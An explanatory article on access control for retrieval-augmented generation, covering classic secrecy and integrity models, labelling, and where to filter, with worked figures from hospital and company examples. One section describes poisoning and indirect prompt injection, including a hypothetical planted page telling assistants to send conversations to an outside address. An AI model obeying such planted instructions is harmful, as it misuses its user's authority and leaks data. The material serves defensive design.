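# Trust-tiered retrieval: giving users of different trust levels different documents in retrieval-augmented systems

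## How retrieval-augmented systems work and what access control adds

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by looking up documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. Hospitals, banks, law firms and other organisations use RAG to get answers from their own files with a general-purpose model. In trust-tiered retrieval, the system assigns each user a trust level, which determines what it may retrieve for them. How much the organisation trusts a document's writer also matters, because text from a barely trusted writer can end up in an answer to a highly trusted user.

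### One question, from index to answer

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) uses the example of a hospital that keeps clinical notes and billing records in one searchable collection. Physicians may read only the clinical notes, and administrators may read only the billing records. Suppose an administrator asks why the insurer refused the claim for Mrs Novak's stay in March.

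A retrieval-augmented system does much of its work before a user asks a question. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into an offline phase, which builds the index, and an online phase, which runs for every query. In the offline phase, the system cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and quote separately. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. The training pushes texts on similar subjects towards similar vectors. The system stores the vectors in a vector database, which doesn't include the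 original files' permissions unless somebody copies them from the source system.

When the administrator's question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness by the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the question is (0.8, 0.6). The insurer's refusal letter, at (0.9, 0.3), scores 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90. A clinical note on why Mrs Novak came in, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.56 + 0.42 = 0.98. The canteen rota, at (−0.2, 0.5), scores 0.14. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k, so with k = 2 it keeps the note and the letter.

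Scoring every chunk in a collection of millions takes too long, so most systems use approximate search. A common index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a layered graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours. As Han and colleagues describe it, the search starts in the sparse top layer, where links span long distances, moves greedily to neighbours closer to the question, and descends layer by layer. In the dense bottom layer, it keeps a queue of candidates, typically five to ten times the number it will return, and selects the top k. Some systems then rerank the results with a slower model that processes the question and each candidate together.

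The system now pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt next to the question. Lewis and colleagues ran their model on each passage separately and weighted the results by how well the passage had matched. In the pipeline that Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out, all k chunks enter a single prompt together. Their notation fits on one line. If q is the question, D the collection, R the retriever and G the language model, the answer is

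y = G(q, R(q, D)).

The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each step depends on the whole prompt, what the model has written so far, and what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Restricting which documents can be retrieved for a user therefore controls only part of what the model can tell them.

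### What the search and the model leave unprotected

The retriever in that formula takes only the question and the collection as inputs, so its scores don't depend on who is asking. Mrs Novak's clinical note came first because it was the most relevant text in the collection, and the inner product has no term that could lower its score when an administrator isn't allowed to read it. This didn't matter for Lewis and colleagues, because anyone may read all of Wikipedia, but it does when an organisation uses the same method on its own files. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, observes that many enterprise RAG systems begin by ranking text on relevance alone, and that similarity search can bring up sensitive text that the organisation's ordinary applications would have hidden.

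Access control adds the missing input. Han and colleagues define a query as a pair, the question's vector and the role of the person asking, and the correct result as the top-k within D(r), the set of vectors that role r may read. The formula becomes

y = G(q, R(q, D(r))).

This changes which search results count as correct. For the administrator, the best result is now the refusal letter followed by the next most relevant billing record. The authorisation filter is the rule that removes the chunks a user may not read.

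Evidence suggests that letting a model see everything and telling it what to keep secret is not an adequate substitute for access control. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a test in which seven models each had a secret word in the prompt while they wrote about something else, and other models tried to guess the word from the text. All seven leaked information about the word. Telling them to suppress it reduced the leakage but did not end it, and made no measurable difference for Anthropic's Opus. When told to avoid the word, most models steered so far from it that the guessers did worse than chance, which means the text still carried information about the secret.

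Models differ in how much their output reveals about secrets in their context. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a decoder trained on models' output could partly recover a two-digit secret from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but never beat chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano, however many examples it trained on. This result favours the last two models, but only for secrets of that length.

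Retrieval is probably a harder case than either test. The experiments hid one word or number unrelated to the task, whereas a retrieved chunk is a whole passage that the search picked because it bears on the question. It is usually put in the prompt so that the model will answer from it, so an instruction to keep it secret conflicts with the purpose of the system. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, similarly concludes that conventional permission rules do little to constrain what a model generates once it has the context.

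### The reader, the writer and the service

Three parties take part in every answer, and an organisation may trust each of them to a different degree.

The reader is the person who asks the system a question. Trusting a reader means being willing to show them certain material. A document's sensitivity label records who may read it.

The writer is whoever produced the text in the index. Arzanipour and colleagues note that one knowledge base may hold pages from Wikipedia and Reddit alongside patient records and notes by a hospital's own staff. Trusting a writer means being willing to rely on what they wrote, and an integrity label records how far a reader can do so. This label is independent of the one for sensitivity. For example, an anonymous complaint about a surgeon may be highly sensitive and quite unreliable, while the hospital's published visiting hours are reliable and open to everyone.

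Writers are easy to overlook because they often break no rule. In classical security, unauthorised modification is a violation, but a temporary employee who edits the ward's wiki page is authorised to do so. The problem arises when the system presents that edit as evidence to a consultant who doesn't know where it came from.

The service, which is the software that runs the search, normally logs in to the document stores with its own credentials. To serve every user, those credentials must give access to every document that any user may read. The service can therefore open clinical notes even when it runs a search for the administrator in the example, who cannot open them herself.

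### Four ways to say who may read what

The vocabulary for permissions is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and an access-control list as the list of principals that may access an object. The list for the file on the complaint against the surgeon might name only the medical director and two personnel officers, so nobody else could open it.

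Lists of names are laborious to maintain as staff come and go. Role-based access control grants permissions to roles and assigns people to roles, so a new physician can read clinical notes from the first day without anyone changing the notes' permissions. Han and colleagues give the example of a hospital that works this way. Each vector in their system carries the set of roles that may read it, and a person with two roles can see everything that either role may see.

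Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on facts about the reader, the document and the circumstances. *AGL-1* lists kinds of facts a company might want to use, including data classification, geography, contractual permissions, entitlements that expire, and the purpose of the request. For example, a rule could let an auditor read a contract if the contract belongs to her region, its classification is no higher than "internal", and today's date falls within her engagement.

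In relationship-based access control, permission depends on how the reader is connected to the document. For example, a physician may read only the notes of patients she is treating, and she loses access when the treatment ends. A role-based rule for physicians would let her read every note in the hospital. Relationship-based control requires an accurate, current record of who is treating whom.

Organisations mix these models freely. A folder's access-control list can name a role, and an attribute rule can test a relationship.

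### Borrowed authority

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or programming error can do. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse, and they gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. Software that can act has privileges beyond the files it may read. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list four kinds: the data a program may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take.

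The retrieval service is hard to reconcile with this principle, because it searches for everyone and so seems to need everyone's privileges. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the danger of holding such broad privileges and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority over that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

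Every check in the story worked as its designers had intended. Hardy blamed the failure on the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using for a given request. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A user would then have to supply a ticket for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to produce a ticket for it.

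A retrieval service that searches with its own credentials has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. The administrator supplies a question, as Hardy's user supplied a file name, and the document store returns the clinical note because it checks the service's credentials rather than hers. This can happen even if she isn't trying to trick the service.

Privilege separation is another way to address the same concentration of power. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split an application into a small privileged part, the monitor, and a larger unprivileged part that deals with the outside world. The larger part must request any privileged operation from the monitor, which performs it only if the request is permissible at that point. They built this into OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login. Its unprivileged part can request a digital signature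 but never receives the signing key, so an attacker who takes over that part still does not have the key. In a RAG system, the untrusted input includes the documents, and the language model is the part most exposed to them.

### False evidence and planted commands

Hostile text can affect a system that retrieves it in two ways. The first is poisoning, in which someone places false or manipulative text where the system will find it, so that the model takes it as evidence. For example, someone adds a page to the hospital's collection falsely saying that the insurer has a new bank account. When a member of staff asks where to send a repayment, the model works normally but gives the wrong account because it relies on that page.

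Prompt injection is text in the model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The planted page might contain no false claims but include an instruction for any assistant reading it to send the rest of the conversation to an outside address. This is possible because the model receives the question, the chunks and the operator's instructions as one stream of text, with no dependable way to separate the instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives inside a document rather than from the person typing.

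Poisoning supplies false evidence and prompt injection supplies commands, and a single document can do both. Published terminology varies. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by where the attacker first intervenes, so it counts a command planted in the collection before retrieval as knowledge poisoning. Classifying attacks by their effect on the model is more useful for judging a defence. For example, checking claims against other sources may expose a false account number, but it does nothing about a command, which contains no claim to check.

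Prompt injection can also make the assistant a confused deputy. An assistant that works for a senior physician has her permissions. If it obeys an instruction that a temporary employee left in a wiki page, it uses the physician's authority to do what the employee wants, even though the authorisation filter let through only chunks she was entitled to read.

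## Deciding who may read each document and whose text to rely on

Somebody must decide who may read what before an authorisation filter can enforce that decision. In the 1970s, researchers at the MITRE Corporation wrote two sets of rules for such decisions for the United States Air Force, one to keep secrets from people who shouldn't read them and the other to keep unreliable text away from people and programs that would depend on it. A retrieval system needs both kinds of protection, but the two sets of rules conflict.

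### A company with four levels of reader

A company's retrieval system might hold 100,000 chunks. Anyone may read 10,000 of them, including those from product manuals and price lists. Another 30,000 are for partners, the firms that resell and install its products, 50,000 are for staff, and 10,000 are for finance. Each level also has access to everything below it, so a customer can retrieve from 10,000 chunks, a partner from 40,000, an employee from 90,000 and the finance director from all 100,000.

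Customers wrote 5,000 of the staff chunks in support tickets. The company has to keep these confidential because they contain names, addresses and complaints. But nobody has checked whether they are true, and a customer can write anything in a ticket, including a false account of what a salesman promised. We assume that the company's employees wrote the other 95,000.

### Rules that protect secrets

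Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer on which users with different clearances share one collection of files. Each file has a classification, which corresponds to a sensitivity label. Files and users also have need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. A program running for a user may have access to a file only if

clearance(user) ≥ classification(file), and

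categories(user) ⊇ categories(file).

The second line means the reader must hold every category marked on the document. An employee with staff clearance therefore can't open a staff document marked "Project Heron" unless she belongs to that project. People usually call this rule "no reading up". A retrieval system should search only D(r), the set of chunks that pass both tests for reader r.

Bell and LaPadula proved that the rule keeps a system secure over time. If every current access passes both tests at the start, the system grants only new accesses that also pass, and no levels change, then every later state is secure. They extended the proof to systems in which levels change during use, provided that users' clearances and categories only grow and files' classifications and categories only shrink. The proof still holds because any access that passed before such a change also passes after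 it.

The proof doesn't cover changes in the other direction, and Bell and LaPadula suspected that allowing them would raise "severe questions" about whether the system was workable. These changes are routine in a company. An employee may leave the finance team during a conversation with the assistant, when the prompt already contains finance chunks that she was entitled to see when they were retrieved. A filter that runs only on new searches won't remove those chunks, so the system has to end the conversation or recheck its contents at every turn.

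A system can be secure in this sense without being useful. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that the theorem would still hold if somebody chose rules that stop users from ever gaining access to information, so a retrieval service that returns nothing to anyone meets their definition of security.

Secrets can also leak through writing. Bell and LaPadula described a program that may append to a file. If it adds information more highly classified than the file, somebody cleared only for the file can read the addition without breaking any rule. Bell (1974) addressed this in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems* with the "*-property" (star property), also known as "no writing down". If a program has one object open for reading and another for writing, the object it writes to must rank at least as high as the one it reads. This rule would stop the finance director's assistant from reading the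 draft budget and posting a summary on the staff wiki, whether or not the summary revealed anything secret.

If the rule applied to a person's full clearance, senior people could not write anything for junior ones. Bell therefore gave each program a current security level that the program can change. The finance director could start a session at partner level before drafting a letter to partners. The assistant would then search only the 40,000 chunks that partners may read, so no finance figure could pass from a retrieved chunk into the letter.

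Bell exempted "trustworthy" programs from the *-property only once someone had shown that they would not cause the leak the property is meant to prevent. A language model is a poor candidate for that exemption, because models in the experiments leaked a word they had been told to keep secret.

### Rules that protect against unreliable text

Bell and LaPadula mentioned the integrity of information only as one of several further criteria a system might have to meet. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) focused on it. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs consult the database, so all of them should be able to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A secrecy level can't express this combination of open reading and restricted writing.

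Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules let even the least trusted writers add text to the most secret files, because information then moves only to a more secret level. Adding a customer's ticket to the staff collection therefore complies with their model.

Biba gave every program and every object an integrity level, and turned the two rules upside down. Writing il for integrity level, he required that

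a program may read an object only if il(program) ≤ il(object), and

a program may modify an object only if il(object) ≤ il(program).

These rules are called "no reading down" and "no writing up". The restriction on writing prevents direct sabotage, such as a customer editing the company's returns policy. The restriction on reading prevents indirect sabotage, in which somebody supplies bad material and a more trusted program does the damage by using it. Biba compared direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in somebody's food.

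Together, the rules stop text from reaching a higher-ranked document through a chain of copies. Suppose one program reads a ticket and writes a summary, and another reads the summary and updates the returns policy. The first program can't rank above the ticket, and the summary can't rank above the first program. The same limits apply at the next step, so if the returns policy ranks above the ticket, the system will refuse at least one step in the chain. Biba proved this for chains of any length.

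Biba called this policy strict integrity. Because it blocks access to a lot of material, he considered two alternatives. Under the ring policy, named after a hardware protection mechanism, the system restricts only writing. Programs may read anything and must check for themselves whether it is sound. An ordinary retrieval system works similarly, since it controls who can edit each document and retrieves any text the reader is permitted to see. However, it usually lacks the check that Biba expected the reading program to make.

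Under the low-water mark policy, a program may also read anything, but its level falls to that of the least reliable object it has read, and it can no longer modify anything above that level. Biba thought this awkward because a single careless read could stop a program from doing its job until somebody restarted it. The policy is more attractive for language models, and some recent designs similarly use labels that follow data through the model. Biba recommended strict integrity for the Air Force's system but accepted that some organisations would find it too cumbersome and do better with the ring policy.

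### Why each document needs two labels

Suppose the company gives every chunk a single rank and applies both reading rules to it. The ban on reading up excludes chunks above the finance director's rank, and the ban on reading down excludes those below it. She can then read only the 10,000 finance chunks and can no longer look up a price in the company's catalogue.

| Reader | Chunks open under the secrecy rule | Of these, written by customers | Chunks open if one rank serves both rules |
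|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Partner | 40,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Employee | 90,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Finance director | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The single rank also fails to exclude text that it should. An employee loses access to the manuals and price lists but can still retrieve all 5,000 tickets, because the tickets' rank of "staff" records how confidential they are, not who wrote them.

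When a company sets levels for secrecy alone, the most trusted readers are exposed to the most customer-written text. In the figures above, customers can retrieve none of the tickets they wrote, while the two most trusted readers can retrieve all of them. Other numbers wouldn't reverse this order, because each higher level adds chunks and removes none, so a reader can always retrieve at least as much outsiders' text as anyone less trusted.

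Tickets make up only 5% of the collection the finance director can search, but if she asks what customers were promised about refunds, the top-k results may all be tickets. She is also the reader best placed to act on a false claim, because she can authorise the refund.

The solution is to give each document separate sensitivity and integrity labels. Biba worked out what a program may do when both sets of rules apply. In general, it may read only objects that are no more secret and no less reliable than it is. It may both read and modify an object whose two levels match its own. If the object is both less secret and less reliable, the program may do neither, because reading would expose it to unreliable text and writing might put secrets into a less secret object. For example, the finance director's assistant would have no access to an anonymous customer's public review of the company's products.

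With two labels and strict enforcement, the director could search 95,000 chunks and the employee 85,000. Both would regain the manuals and lose only the tickets. This is much better than using one rank, but still wrong for this company, because its support staff have to read tickets to answer them. Biba's reading rule is therefore too restrictive to apply to every search.

The system still needs the integrity label to distinguish a complaint from a policy. How to use the label is a separate choice. When the system retrieves a ticket, it could exclude the ticket, rank it lower or show its origin.

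Designs for tiered retrieval don't always record how reliable a document's author is. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a system based on NATO's four security classifications, plus a category for unclassified material. Each user has one or more roles and exactly one clearance, each document has exactly one classification, and the vector database filters on both role and clearance. The design doesn't record author reliability, so the filter would treat a staff memo and a customer's complaint the same way if they had the same classification and permitted roles.

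### Assigning people to levels

A login identifies the account making a request, but the system needs other records to determine what that account may read. According to Özgür and Uygun, most enterprises already map users to roles, either in a directory service such as Microsoft's Active Directory or in the database of their business-planning software. The retrieval application must be able to query these records or hold its own copy.

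In the example company, a customer might need only a confirmed email address. A partner's level depends on a contract, which names a firm and has an end date. An employee's level comes from her employment record. For the finance level, the company might also require a role in the finance department and a background check.

Each kind of evidence can go out of date or prove less than it seems to. A partner's account may keep working after the partner's contract ends because the legal department's contract files are separate from the account system. People at a partner firm may share one login with a subcontractor the company has never heard of. An employee who moves from finance to marketing may receive the new role without losing the old one. If the system lets people read whatever any of their roles allows, she can still read the financial accounts. If the retrieval application copies the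 directory once a night, a person dismissed in the morning can keep searching until the next copy. When a record is missing or contradictory, the safest default is to give the person public-level access and a quick way to correct the mistake.

The company also has to decide how far it trusts people as writers. Biba thought that one judgement could largely cover both reading and writing, because somebody trusted not to disclose information is unlikely to alter it maliciously. In his scheme, a person's clearance sets a range of integrity levels, and a program running for that person gets a level within the range, no higher than its task requires.

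This argument is about malice, and it is weaker for companies than for armies, because honest mistakes are probably the greater danger for most company documents. Biba acknowledged that his rules do little to prevent them. A new accountant may need to read the whole ledger in her first week, before her notes on tax law are worth relying on. An outside engineer who certifies the company's products may be cleared to read only the manuals, yet her report on a faulty valve may be the most reliable document on the subject. If the company judged their writing by what they are cleared to read, it would rely too much on the accountant's notes and too little on the engineer's report.

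### Labelling documents

Biba based a document's secrecy level on the harm that disclosure could do, and its integrity level on the harm that sabotage could do. The two levels can be far apart. A safety manual for a gas boiler, for example, has the lowest secrecy level because everyone should be able to read it, but its integrity level should be very high because a forged instruction could kill somebody.

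An integrity level in this sense describes how much protection a document needs, whereas retrieval depends mainly on how reliable the source of an existing text was. Under the ban on writing up, the level can indicate both. If only approved engineers have ever been able to change the manual, its high level is also evidence of who wrote it. The level doesn't provide that evidence when a company assigns labels to documents it already has. A ticket about a gas leak may be extremely important, but that doesn't make the customer's diagnosis reliable.

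The easiest way to assign both labels is by the system a document comes from. Everything exported from the ticketing system can be labelled "staff" for sensitivity and "customer-written" for integrity, without anyone reading it. This works as long as the text stays where it was written. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a wiki page, a rule based on the source labels the customer's words as staff-written. Biba's rules would give the page the lower of the two integrity levels, which is safe but also lowers the level of the employee's own text. Labelling each chunk separately avoids this if the system can find where the quotation begins and ends.

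Author fields are more specific, but they often identify the wrong person, such as the assistant who uploaded the file or the owner of the template it started from. A document with several authors also needs a rule for combining their trust levels, and the cautious choice is to use the lowest.

Review by a qualified person can justify a higher integrity label. For example, an engineer might confirm a customer's description of a fault and approve it as a known issue. Her approval applies only to the text she read. If the label stayed in place after an edit, anyone who can edit the page could add text that appears to have her approval, so the system should remove the approval whenever the text changes.

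Defaults also cause wrong labels. When a document inherits its sensitivity label from a folder, a salary spreadsheet saved among the press releases is labeled public. People may also choose the most restrictive label for everything to avoid blame, and colleagues who then can't find what they need will send each other unlabeled copies.

Labels that give too many people access are easier to notice than labels that give too few. If the company wrongly labels 1% of its finance chunks "staff", every employee can retrieve 100 chunks that they shouldn't see, and sooner or later somebody is likely to notice one. If it wrongly labels 1% of its staff chunks "finance", 500 chunks disappear from employees' searches, and the answers get slightly worse without any error message. A company that checks its labels only for leaks will not find these wrongly restricted chunks.

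### Permissions that were already too broad

A company can have its retrieval system copy the permissions in its document stores instead of labeling everything from scratch. These permissions are often discretionary, Biba's term for those that users can change as they work. He contrasted these with mandatory levels, which an outside authority fixes for as long as the document exists.

Biba concluded that discretionary access-control lists give only limited protection against improper changes where users come and go quickly and share a lot of data. On Multics, the operating system he was writing about, anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves or others access to everything in it, so a file's access list didn't show who might gain access later. He suggested a tool that would list everyone who could gain access to a given file.

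Broad sharing makes it similarly hard to keep documents secret. The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) starts from a comic video posted that December. In the video, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's own files, to help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a confidential restructuring plan and advises her to prepare for losing her job in February.

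The employee is fictional. According to John, Microsoft says Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anybody intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot, and publishes a guide to cleaning up permissions.

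The filter can therefore work as designed and still reveal the plan. Suppose somebody at the example company once shared a folder of 300 finance chunks with all staff to save time during an audit, so every employee can now retrieve from 90,300 chunks instead of 90,000. Before the company had an assistant, an employee would have had to know about the folder or come across it while searching for something else. Now she can ask what will happen to her team next year, and the search puts the restructuring plan first because it is the best match.

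Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells tools for monitoring such agents, and the article gives no count and no names of affected companies. His account is reasonable evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't show how common it is.

His explanation doesn't depend on the number of cases. He argues that companies built their permission systems for people and relied on the effort of searching to discourage the curious. An assistant removes that effort. The employee was always permitted to open the file, so the assistant hasn't breached her permissions, but it has raised the chance that she finds the file from very small to almost certain. The company had been depending on that small chance without ever writing it down as a control.

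An accurate copy of the permissions includes any errors in them. A company can reduce this risk by leaving widely shared sites out of the index until their owners confirm who should read them. Before launch, it can also test the system from an ordinary employee's account by asking about salaries, dismissals and disciplinary cases, where answers would do the most harm.

Correctly applied labels can also fail. John recounts that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a code error that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the people asking already had access to them. The error bypassed a restriction on what the assistant could process. A company may well want such a restriction, for example to keep legal advice out of summaries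 that people forward without thinking. It then needs separate labels for the assistant and the reader, because their permissions can differ for the same email.

### Material that is dangerous in the wrong hands

A company may also want to restrict a document because of what a reader could do with it. Suppose the example company makes industrial control equipment, and 400 of its staff chunks contain working attack code for flaws it hasn't yet fixed. Under the four levels, every employee can read these chunks, including the finance director, who has no use for them, but the university researcher who discovered half of the flaws can't, because she counts as a customer. Raising her to staff level would give her the attack code but also tens of thousands of internal documents.

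Bell and LaPadula's need-to-know categories solve this better. The company can give the 400 chunks the lowest classification and mark them with a category such as "vulnerability research", which it grants only to people it has vetted. The researcher can then read them with only a customer's clearance, because she holds the category. The finance director has the highest clearance in the company but doesn't hold the category, so she can retrieve only the other 99,600 chunks.

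Vetting for this category has to cover who the person is, what she needs the material for and who would be accountable for her if she misused it. It has to happen before she gets access, because the company can't take back a method she has already read, even if it later withdraws her category.

Özgür and Uygun propose applying such restrictions in retrieval itself. Their motivating case is a NATO system in which a user cleared only for Confidential material must not be able to reproduce a Secret document. They point out that one subject can span the whole range of classifications. The size of the F-35 fighter might be unclassified, for example, while information about the paint that affects how it appears on radar is top secret, so a label for "aircraft" would be far too coarse. They describe and diagram the architecture but report no tests of it.

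Lewis and colleagues' results showed that a model can also answer from what it learned in training, which may include public text about similar attacks. Özgür and Uygun address part of this problem by dividing the model as well as the documents. They propose training a separate expert network for each combination of role and classification, or 20 experts for a company with four roles and five levels. A router then sends each query only to the experts that the user is cleared for. This would keep users from reaching what the other experts learned from the organisation's own files, but every expert could still use what the original model learned from the internet.

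A developer can instead vary the model's safeguards, so that it answers a question from a vetted researcher but refuses it from anyone else. This control can cover knowledge from training, which a document filter can't reach, but it depends on the model recognising a dangerous request however the user words it. A document filter doesn't have to interpret the request, because no wording can make the model copy the 400 chunks from a prompt that doesn't contain them. For material of this kind, the company needs the filter to protect its own documents and the safeguards to limit what the model can supply without those documents.

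## Where to apply the filter: before, during or after the search

A sensitivity label protects a document only if the system checks it against the reader's permissions. The system can do this before, during or after the search, using either an exact rule or a language model's judgment. With an exact rule, all three positions withhold the same restricted documents, but they differ widely in how much computation they need and how much permitted material they find.

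### The condition for secure retrieval

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define secure retrieval as a set. When user u asks question q of a collection D, the system may return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

Here θ is the relevance threshold, and P is the policy, which returns "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. A chunk must pass both tests, so a high relevance score can't make up for a denial. The draft budget may be the best match for a customer's question about next year's prices, but the system must still leave it out.

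With a fixed relevance threshold, removing the forbidden chunks before or after the irrelevant ones leaves the same set. Most retrieval systems, however, keep the k best chunks, so the order matters. In the hospital example, taking the top two chunks and then removing the clinical note leaves the administrator with only the insurer's refusal letter. Filtering first also gives the administrator the next best billing record.

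Neither order shows her the note, so both are secure, but only the second gives the result that Han and colleagues define as correct. A system can therefore leak nothing and still have poor recall, meaning it finds only a small share of the relevant chunks its readers may see.

### A separate index for each level

The most direct design gives each trust level its own index, and readers search only the index for their level. The example company's four indexes would store 10,000 + 40,000 + 90,000 + 100,000 = 240,000 chunks for a collection of 100,000, because a public price list, for example, has to be in all four. But each search runs at full speed and loses no recall to filtering, since every chunk in the index is permitted. *Curator* (2024) describes another advantage, which is that an index built for one tenant can fit the distribution of that tenant's vectors.

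The company could also store every chunk once, in four indexes that don't overlap. To answer the finance director's question, the system would then have to search all four and merge the results. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) models search time as growing with the logarithm of an index's size, so searching a small index is not much faster than searching a large one. By that formula, her four searches take about 3.4 times as much work as one search of 100,000 chunks. Running them in parallel would shorten her wait but not reduce the work.

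Permissions rarely form four levels that each contain the one below. Zhong and colleagues simulated less orderly permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles over a million rows of Wikipedia text. One index per role took between 3.5 and 7 times the storage of a single shared index. One index for every combination of roles that somebody held took up to 408 times as much and was only a little faster. Need-to-know categories can also produce many combinations. If employees can belong to any mix of ten projects, there are 1,024 possible combinations at a single level.

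Because no filter runs during these searches, errors happen earlier, when the system chooses the wrong index for a reader or puts a chunk in the wrong index. Sending a customer's question to the employee index by mistake exposes 80,000 extra chunks to that customer. Moving a document from staff to finance also requires deleting it from the employee index, because a copy left there stays readable. Han and colleagues see one advantage in separate indexes, which is that a change of permissions involves only the indexes it affects, whereas removing a role's vectors from one big graph can cut the graph's links and force a complete rebuild.

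### Filtering after the search

Post-filtering needs only one index, so the system stores nothing twice. It searches all 100,000 chunks, fetches more candidates than it needs, and drops those the reader isn't allowed to read. This works with almost any search engine.

Suppose the model should receive five chunks and the system fetches 25 candidates. If permission is unrelated to relevance, each candidate has a 10% chance of being open to a customer. On average, 2.5 candidates pass the filter. Fewer than five pass about 90% of the time, and none pass 7% of the time.

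| Reader | Share of chunks permitted | Average number left from 25 candidates | Chance that fewer than five are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 10% | 2.5 | 90% |
| Partner | 40% | 10 | 1% |
| Employee | 90% | 22.5 | almost 0% |
| Finance director | 100% | 25 | 0% |

The least trusted readers therefore get the worst answers, even to questions that public documents answer fully. Fetching more candidates helps. With 50 candidates, an average of five chunks pass the filter, but fewer than five pass 43% of the time. Fetching 100 candidates reduces that to about 2%. Zhong and colleagues give 1,000 candidates as a typical upper limit in vector databases such as pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension. Even at that limit, a reader who is allowed to see less than 0.5% of a collection will get fewer than five chunks on average.

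The system can also repeat the search with more candidates until it finds enough permitted documents. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) reports that the vector database Milvus starts with k candidates and doubles the number until at least k of them are permitted. For a typical customer question, that would mean searches for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 candidates. The paper describes this method as inefficient because it repeats the search.

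All these figures assume that permission and relevance are independent, but often they aren't. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a filter's global selectivity, the share of the whole collection that passes it, from its local selectivity, the share that passes among the chunks nearest to the question. When a customer asks how to reset a valve, most of the nearest chunks are from public manuals, and 20 of the 25 may pass the filter. When she asks why prices went up, the nearest 25 may all be staff memos, and the filter then removes every one, even if a public announcement ranks thirtieth. The global selectivity is 10% in both cases. The company therefore can't tell from its permission counts alone how many candidates to retrieve, and has to test with questions its customers actually ask.

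Post-filtering also carries a security risk that filtering before or during the search reduces. The search returns forbidden chunks to the application, which holds them in memory until the filter runs. Any step a developer adds between the search and the filter, such as a debugging log or a call to an outside reranking service, also receives those chunks.

### Filtering inside the search

In the simplest form of pre-filtering, the system looks up the permitted chunks and scores the question against each one. Because this search is exact, it doesn't miss any of the best matches. A customer's question requires 10,000 comparisons. With vectors of 768 numbers, that is fewer than eight million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds.

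The work grows in proportion to the number of permitted chunks. In a collection of 100 million, the same 10% would mean scoring ten million chunks for every question. *Curator* (Jin, Maggs and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the index first described in 2024, notes that even narrow filters can match tens of thousands of vectors in large collections, so scanning them takes a lot of computation.

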